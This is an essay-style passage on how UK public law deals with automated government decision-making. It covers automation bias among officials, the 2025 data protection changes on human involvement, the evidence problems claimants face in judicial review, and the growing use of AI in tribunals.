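Testing an automated system before use takes time, and the delay can also harm people, such as visa applicants who wait months for a decision under the existing system. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested in a speech that imaginative use of automation could make administration "more responsive to individual needs". If he is right, testing also delays that improvement.

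Testing will also miss some problems. The early trials of the EU Settlement Scheme mainly involved people whose records were likely to be easy to match. In *Bridges*, the supplier typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, so even a good test would soon have been out of date.

The Court of Appeal answered that the duty "does not require the impossible" and continues for as long as the system is in use. The duty requires a serious inquiry, repeated when circumstances change, but not proof that a system is safe. Schwarzmann adds that a department saves nothing if it later has to fight claims, withdraw the tool and take the decisions again. The roughly 12,500 appeals in the English-test affair support her point.

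The objection does affect how much testing is sensible. A government can reasonably introduce a tool that only speeds up approvals, and leaves every other case to an official, with less evidence than it would need for a tool that marks people as suspects. The general statements of the precautionary approach would be more useful if they included this distinction.

### When officials trust the computer

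Departments often point to human review as the protection against whatever testing has missed. Tomlinson and Tatiana Kazim, of the Public Law Project, examined how far departments can rely on it in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). Researchers first noticed automation bias in cockpit crews, and distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not raise it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. The visa streaming tool could have led to both. An official might have overlooked a forged document in an application rated green, or refused a sound application because it was rated red.

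According to a 2012 review of 74 papers, automation bias is "a fairly robust and generic effect", but most of the research came from fields such as aviation and healthcare, not government offices. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good automated advice. Kazim and Tomlinson therefore identified four factors that make the bias more or less likely.

In a 2003 study, participants at first assumed that an automated aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the aid might go wrong. The explanation made them rely on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted. Explaining a system to officials may therefore not make them more critical of it.

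Cognitive load, the mental effort a job demands, also matters. People rely on software when they have several tasks to do at once, when a single task is complex, or when the software's answer is hard to check, and they may do so even if they do not much trust it. Having too little to do can have a similar effect, because people stop paying attention. An official with a huge backlog may therefore be a poor safeguard, and so may one who only clicks "confirm".

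Studies suggest that decision-makers check more closely when missing something would have serious consequences. This may not protect applicants, since an official may worry more about letting in the wrong person than about wrongly refusing someone.

Stereotypes can affect which advice people accept. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions were more likely to override an algorithm's recommendation and impose harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties took up the new practice more readily, but individual judges also treated similar defendants differently. In such a case, human review adds a bias that the recommendation did not contain.

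### The Dutch experiments

The most relevant evidence for government comes from three studies that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. Kazim and Tomlinson describe the resulting paper as the first on automation bias in public administration.

Participants imagined they were school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation by a human resources officer and a number predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. If automation bias affected their decisions, the first group should have followed the number more often.

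The difference between how often participants followed the algorithm and how often they followed the human expert was small and statistically insignificant, both in the original study and in a second version that varied the teachers' names. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, participants were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The researchers linked this to a scandal that had just been widely reported in the Netherlands, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took account of nationality to select childcare benefit claims for investigation.

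The version with varied names tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. One group saw three teachers with traditionally Dutch names. For the other group, the teacher with the lowest score had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

Kazim and Tomlinson seem right to conclude that automation bias could arise in government but that nobody should presume it whenever an official works with software. The experiments show that people do not automatically defer to an algorithm that is new to them. They are less informative about a caseworker who has used the same tool every day for two years and has rarely seen it fail. The researchers suggested that many participants had little experience of what AI could do, whereas pilots and doctors in the older studies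 routinely used equipment they had good reason to trust. The last experiment also ended before chatbots made AI familiar in most offices.

The finding on stereotypes is arguably more worrying for immigration decisions. It comes from the second study, which did not involve civil servants, so it is not direct evidence about officials. But if caseworkers behave in the same way, they will correct the software's mistakes less often for the groups that most need the correction. A department could have a respectable overall rate of overrides and still have this problem.

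### Two legal cases

Kazim and Tomlinson think existing grounds of judicial review can deal with the effects of automation bias, although they noted in 2023 that courts had not yet applied those grounds to automation bias. A claim is harder to win if the claimant has to prove that the bias exists.

A decision is easier to challenge when an official has visibly ignored a relevant fact. Suppose the council's software marks a parking permit application as doubtful because the tax record is blank. The applicant has attached a tenancy agreement, but the officer's refusal letter mentions only the tax record. The applicant can argue that the officer failed to take account of a relevant consideration, and the file and letter may be enough to prove it. The court need not decide whether the officer trusted the computer too much, was in a hurry or missed the attachment. If the officer needed more information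 and never asked for it, the officer may also have breached the duty of inquiry. Kazim and Tomlinson caution that the duty to consider relevant matters is limited in scope, so the claim would not succeed for every fact an applicant thinks important.

The case is harder when a triage system ranks applications by risk and officials refuse every one it marks as high risk. They have arguably fettered their discretion by treating the mark as the decision. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970), in which a planning minister acted unlawfully by effectively letting the agriculture minister's objection decide an application to dig for gravel. Officials could come to defer to software in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who defer to a product may have improperly handed their discretion to the company that developed it.

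If officials refuse all 1,000 applications marked as high risk, they may have stopped thinking, or they may have read every file and found that the tool was right. The claimant needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. They could compare applicants just above and just below the high-risk line, who should be very similar. If officials refuse 90% of those just above it and 30% of those just below, the label is probably affecting the outcome. Even then, the department could reply that officials find more problems in high-risk files because they examine them more closely. The court might need to see a sample of the files or hear from experts on the statistics.

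Officials are unlikely to admit that they always follow the computer's output. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the bias to develop gradually, perhaps without anyone noticing, and to be easier to see in data on decision patterns than in any single file. An applicant normally sees only one refusal, which may look reasonable. The patterns can be seen only if the department collects detailed enough data and publishes it, and often it does neither.

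The harder case is plausible. The Justice Gap reports the Chief Inspector's concern that officials might rely too heavily on the visa streaming tool, and Universal Credit claimants' complaints that staff seemed unable or unwilling to contradict the computer. Neither establishes how often this happens. Kazim and Tomlinson would prefer departments to prevent the problem by improving their data and training their officials.

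### The statutory rule on human involvement

Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, an organisation generally could not make a significant decision about someone by wholly automated means, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this article. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retrospectively.

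Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so it still counts if a person approves it without properly considering it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person concerned. Organisations can now automate many decisions of this kind, provided the person affected can make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Tighter restrictions remain for especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Separate rules for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making*, count a legal effect as significant only if it is adverse.

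*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that an organisation may also have to provide it to comply with the law. If an officer merely confirms the software's refusals, the decisions may count as solely automated, in which case the safeguards apply. If the officer really considers each case, these safeguards do not apply, though ordinary public law still does. A department therefore has a reason to describe its human review as meaningful, and an applicant who disagrees faces much the same problem of proof as in the triage case.

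What counts as meaningful human involvement may also change, because ministers gain a power to specify when it has taken place, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*. *Data protection and privacy*, the part of the Act that contains the new rules, requires Parliament to approve any regulations made under this power. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance.

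The Public Law Project opposed the change. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the charity said the bill would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where those decisions used sensitive data. Kazim and Tomlinson's article predates the Act. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* also criticised the bill, but called the old rule an "imperfect backstop".

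In a complaint to the regulator, described in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International alleges that the Home Office uses two algorithms in immigration enforcement without adequate human review, and that migrants know too little about them to mount a challenge. The Home Office could answer part of the complaint by publishing how often officials reject each tool's recommendations, and what happens in those cases.

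## Judicial review and other redress

A migrant who suspects that officials never reject an enforcement tool's recommendations still has to prove it in court. In their 2020 article on evidence, Tomlinson and colleagues argued that public law principles achieve little if nobody can prove that a public body has broken them. The file and decision letter usually record some of an official's reasoning, but there may be no such record when software makes the decision. They feared that parts of automated systems could become "practically immune from judicial review".

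Public law textbooks say little about evidence, since judges in these cases seldom have to settle disputed facts. Tomlinson and his co-authors thought this was out of date, and *RF* (2017) supports them. The government had changed a disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, so that people who struggled to travel because of psychological distress got less help than others. It relied on a statistical analysis that did not persuade Mr Justice Mostyn. He said that without proper research, the department's view was "no more than a subjective opinion or hypothesis". The government did not appeal, and announced a review of about 1.6 million benefit claims that it expected to give about 220,000 people more money. *RF* did not involve automation, but the claim would have been much harder to win if the department's analysis had stayed hidden.

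Tomlinson and colleagues predicted seven effects of automation on this kind of litigation. Claimants would rely more on documents from a system's design, try new ways of finding facts and make more use of data protection law. Courts would have to hear from more experts and decide how far older principles require disclosure and who must prove what. Parts of the procedure, such as the time limit, would need to become more flexible or change.

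### Finding out how a system works

Building a government system produces many documents, which may include a data protection impact assessment (which considers the risks to people's personal data), data-sharing agreements, user research and training manuals. These often explain in plain language what the code should do, so a lawyer can use them without being able to read the code.

The weakness of these documents, as the authors acknowledge, is that they record what officials intended. A manual may tell caseworkers to read every file the software marks as high risk, but it does not prove they do. The documents can also be poor. In *Decision making machines*, Lewin and Clapp (2026) summarise *Hurfurt*, a recent First-tier Tribunal decision in a dispute over information involving the Department for Work and Pensions. The main points they list include an inadequate privacy notice and impact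 assessments that did not focus on the risks to personal data.

Claimants may therefore try to test the system itself. The article borrows two techniques from research on websites. In a "scraping audit", a researcher sends a platform many queries and compares the answers. In a "sock puppet audit", a program poses as different users to see whether the platform treats them differently. Either could work on a public benefits calculator, but sending the Home Office invented visa applications to test its system would probably be a crime.

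Data protection law looks more promising because it can entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Scholars disagree about whether this includes an explanation of the individual result. This route has brought litigants little success, despite the prediction that they would depend on it. In *Struggling to combat the code* (November 2025), Sinclair found no UK court decision in which anyone had successfully relied on this right or on the old Article 22. She also criticised the UK regulator, which issued no enforcement notices and only two data protection fines in 2024/25, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 200.

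The common law may fill some of the gap for simple tools, as it did in *Ames*, *Eisai* and *Savva*. For more complex ones, the court will probably need an expert. Judges usually discourage expert evidence in judicial review, but they may allow it where a claimant alleges a serious technical error. Tomlinson and colleagues thought challenges to automated systems would often qualify. They also expected lawyers to learn the basics, which they considered no harder than the environmental models courts already deal with.

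Lord Sales proposed a different solution in a 2019 lecture. A court could send the code to an "algorithm commission" or an independent expert for a report. This would help claimants who cannot afford an expert, and a department might be more willing to show confidential code to a neutral body. But the expert may learn little about a machine-learning system from its code alone, and would also need data on its results. The proposal has not advanced much, and Lord Sales mentions the commission only in a footnote in his 2024 and 2025 lectures.

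### The burden of proof

Tomlinson and colleagues ask whether an applicant who shows that software made a mistake in her case must also prove that the whole system is flawed. For example, a department's software might wrongly treat every gap in a person's tax record as time spent abroad. Because the software applies the same logic to everyone, the department could argue that she is really challenging all its decisions and needs evidence about all of them.

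Tomlinson and his co-authors suggest that courts could require less proof from claimants when a system is more opaque, or decide at what point government must explain how the system works. The duty of inquiry could support this, since a department ought to have looked into the risks of its own software. They also argue on practical grounds that government should produce the evidence, because its digital systems can easily record their own workings.

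Lord Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, largely agreed. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he said, courts could require the public body to explain the system and its results. Similarly, if a party chooses not to call an available witness who could explain important facts, courts may already infer that the evidence would not have helped that party. If a public body cannot explain its system at all, he added, courts might have to presume that the decision was unlawful and send it back to a human official.

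That presumption would remove much of the advantage a department gains from opacity, but it could also lead a court to rule against an accurate system that nobody can explain. Sales left it out of his November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, and neither lecture binds a court.

Challenges to whole systems have also become harder since the 2020 article, which set out the test from *Detention Action* (2015). Under that test, a court looks at the full run of cases and asks whether unfairness is inherent in the system. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court took a stricter approach to policies. A court should ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead them to treat an identifiable and significant number of cases unlawfully. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, warned against using the older test for software, partly because courts are badly placed to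 judge from statistics how much risk of unfairness is too much. A claimant with strong statistics on errors may therefore still lose a general unfairness claim if she cannot identify the part of the system that causes the errors.

### Three months to bring a claim

A claimant must apply for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds first arise. Tomlinson and colleagues thought meeting this deadline might be impossible when an automated system is opaque.

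An imaginary applicant, Elena, receives a visa refusal on 2 March 2026. She has no right of appeal, and the letter does not mention software. On 8 April a charity tells her that the department scores applications, and she sends a freedom of information request the same day. The department has 20 working days to answer. On 7 May it refuses, because the details might help people game the tool. Elena asks for an internal review the next day. If that takes another 20 working days, she will hear on 8 June, about a week after her deadline for bringing a claim. She could also request her personal data. The department should normally respond within a month, but it can take up to two months longer if the request is complex.

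Elena could start her claim in May with what she has, but to continue she would need the court's permission, which requires an arguable case. The court can extend the deadline, and Sales thinks judges should be more willing to do so for automated systems. But extensions leave public bodies unsure for longer which of their decisions will stand, and a late ruling against a tool that has sorted 50,000 applications causes more disruption than an early one.

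Earlier disclosure might help Elena more. The duty of candour requires a public body to tell the court the relevant facts, including those that damage its case, but judges have differed on when the duty begins. In 2022 the High Court proceeded on the basis that it covers letters sent before a claim. In 2023 the court said that the duty usually begins once a judge has given permission for the claim to proceed. Sales prefers the earlier date for automated systems because claimants need the information to get permission. On that view, Elena's lawyer could write to the department in April and expect a frank account of the scoring tool in its reply, normally within two weeks.

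### When candour fails

Candour still depends on the public body being honest and thorough about its own records. In *Citizens UK* (2018), for example, a charity challenged the fast-track process the Home Office had used to decide which unaccompanied children could come from France to claim asylum. The High Court judge ruled for the government without seeing some important evidence, which emerged only on appeal.

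The missing evidence concerned the reasons for refusing children. French officials had asked for fuller reasons, and the British side had said no, partly because giving them might lead to legal challenges. The Court of Appeal found that the High Court had in effect been misled on this and two related points. Lord Justice Singh called it "a serious breach of the duty of candour and co-operation", though not necessarily one committed in bad faith.

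The case involved no algorithm, and the officials could have found the evidence in their own correspondence, but they failed to produce it. With software, the department itself may not know the answer, particularly if a supplier built the system. Tomlinson and colleagues admitted that nobody had good data on how often the duty of candour fails, so one bad case cannot show that it generally does not work.

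Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code*, propose making algorithmic audits part of a stronger duty of candour, so that courts learn more about a system and the data behind it. An audit can find errors that nobody has looked for, as well as revealing what a department already knows. It would also be slow and expensive, and a court would have to decide which claims justify one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would combine audits with compulsory impact assessments before government uses a system, and a good assessment should make the later audit easier.

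A Public Law Project study, described in the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, is investigating what information claimants need and at what stage. Its researchers, Caroline Selman and Arianne Griffith, are interviewing lawyers and others involved in these cases and consulting public officials. Their results should make it clearer whether candour, the time limit or something else stops most claims.

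### Too few judgments

The best-known successes so far are *Bridges*, on facial recognition, and *Johnson* (2020), on Universal Credit. The benefit's software reduced each monthly payment according to the claimant's wages that month. If payday fell on a weekend, an employer might pay early, and the claimant could receive two salaries in one month. The software then counted both as that month's earnings and cut the benefit sharply. Sales (2025) explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that the government defended the rule as necessary for simple, automated calculation. The Court of Appeal found the result irrational.

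*Johnson* shows that courts will not always accept administrative convenience as an excuse. But the fault in that case was in a rule that anyone could read, and the Court of Appeal decided *Bridges* without having to work out how the software recognised a face. Neither case tested the 2020 article's main concern, which is how to prove an error inside a system that outsiders cannot understand.

Sinclair doubts that arguing irrationality will often help claimants. In *Pantellerisco*, another Universal Credit case, the Court of Appeal stressed the "extraordinary complexity" of designing such a system and the practical and political judgments involved. She thinks the rules on fair process, such as the duties to give notice and consider only relevant matters, are more suitable. This is compatible with most of Tomlinson's work, since Kazim and Tomlinson also rely mainly on how officials reach decisions.

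Her harder question is whether the law is unclear or departments do not follow it. If they are not following it, clearer principles will achieve little without better enforcement.

Tomlinson and Thomas (2025), in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, identify two risks that arise because so few cases have produced judgments. Public bodies may roll out AI systems widely and discover only later that they are unlawful. Or a system of doubtful legality may become so embedded in daily work that a court faces an almost impossible choice when someone finally challenges it.

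Australia's Robodebt programme illustrates the first danger. It calculated welfare debts by wrongly assuming that people's income was spread evenly over time. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, according to figures Sales takes from McGurk and Tomlinson's book. Britain could face a similar problem. A minister's officials can generally take decisions in the minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that software can too. A court ruling that it cannot do so could undermine every fully automated decision made under the same power.

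Asylum decisions may become an example of the second danger. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two Home Office tools, one that summarises cases and one that searches policy. The department intended to introduce the summarising tool in January 2026. If caseworkers use its summaries for five years and a court then finds that they leave out important evidence, the Home Office may have to reopen thousands of refusals.

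Tomlinson and Thomas suggest finding ways to bring claims before the courts, using forms of redress outside the courts, and making remedies more flexible. For instance, a court might give a department six months to fix its software instead of ordering it to stop using the software at once. Sales also favours orders that avoid scrapping an expensive and generally effective system. That is sensible if payments would otherwise stop, but the department could keep applying the faulty rule to other people for months after someone wins a case against it.

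Settlements make the shortage of rulings worse. The settlement over the visa streaming tool, for example, left other departments without a ruling to follow. Sales argues that judicial review also guides future behaviour, because government lawyers apply the principles from each case when they advise on new policies. This requires at least some cases, though a few can be enough.

### From existing law to new legislation

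The 2020 article assumed that existing public law would apply to automation and did not discuss whether this was the best arrangement. Tomlinson's more recent work is less relaxed about this. In July 2025 he and the barrister Brendan McGurk KC published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Law*. According to Monckton Chambers' *Publication of new practitioners’ text on Artificial Intelligence and Public Law* (2025), the book covers equality, human rights, procurement, data protection and private law as well as judicial review. In a Law Society Gazette review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Public Law*, Pickup names *Bridges* and *Johnson* as the book's two standout cases but would have liked more practical examples.

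In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, a blog post for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Tomlinson and McGurk say that deep uncertainty remains about how, or even whether, existing law can govern government AI effectively. They argue that the lack of robust, enforceable regulation exposes people to a greater risk of error. They say it is also bad for government, because one adverse judgment could disrupt services that have come to depend on an AI system.

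Tomlinson and McGurk therefore welcome the prospect of legislation. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, has called a legal framework for automated decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law". It will consider whether England and Wales need one general statute or separate reforms in particular areas. Tomlinson and McGurk expect this to take several years, and courts and departments will have to rely on the present law in the meantime.

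### Appeals and tribunals

Many people can appeal to a tribunal instead of seeking judicial review, and tribunals resolve more than 300,000 appeals a year. An appeal on the merits avoids much of the evidence problem. The tribunal doesn't need to find out why software marked a permit application as doubtful if it can read the tenancy agreement and decide for itself. But a successful appeal corrects only one decision, and the software may make the same mistake in later cases.

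In his 2024 note for the Nuffield Foundation, Tomlinson suggested that AI could help government learn from these cases. Officials often repeat errors because nobody has time to read thousands of appeal decisions and report the problems to the people who can change the process. Software could look for patterns, such as a type of evidence that caseworkers repeatedly reject but tribunals accept. The Home Office could have used such software to analyse its defeats in the English-test affair. The analysis would help only if managers acted on it.

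Tomlinson's question about whether AI could improve appeals is already practical. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reports that people without lawyers, practitioners and judges increasingly use general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude informally. Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, said in a May 2026 speech that Lewin and Clapp quote that such tools can turn someone's account of a grievance into a claim good enough to get "through the court door".

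That could make a real difference to a person who cannot write a formal document or pay a lawyer. It would help Elena less, because a chatbot can draft her claim but cannot tell her how a secret scoring tool works. It may also invent legal authorities, and a court may be less forgiving of a false citation than of clumsy writing.

Tribunals are adopting AI as well. The courts and tribunals service, HMCTS (2026), is exploring its use for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training materials encourage immigration judges to use AI to outline cases and summarise bundles of evidence. With a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, tribunals have an obvious reason to want to save time. But an appeal is meant to be a fresh look at the evidence. If the Home Office's software and the tribunal's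 software both leave the same detail out of their summaries, the judge may never notice it.

There is little public evidence on how well such tools perform. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) mapped 45 tools in use or development across the justice system and found published evaluations for only a small minority.

Tomlinson and Susannah Paul of the University of Glasgow are studying how tribunals might use AI, in a project that runs from 2026 to 2027. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Using AI in administrative tribunals*, they will interview 30 to 40 tribunal users, advisers, administrators and judges about what AI might do over the next decade. In two workshops, AI and justice experts will then discuss which ideas are plausible. The project should help tribunals choose what to try, but its plan does not include testing any tool on real appeals.
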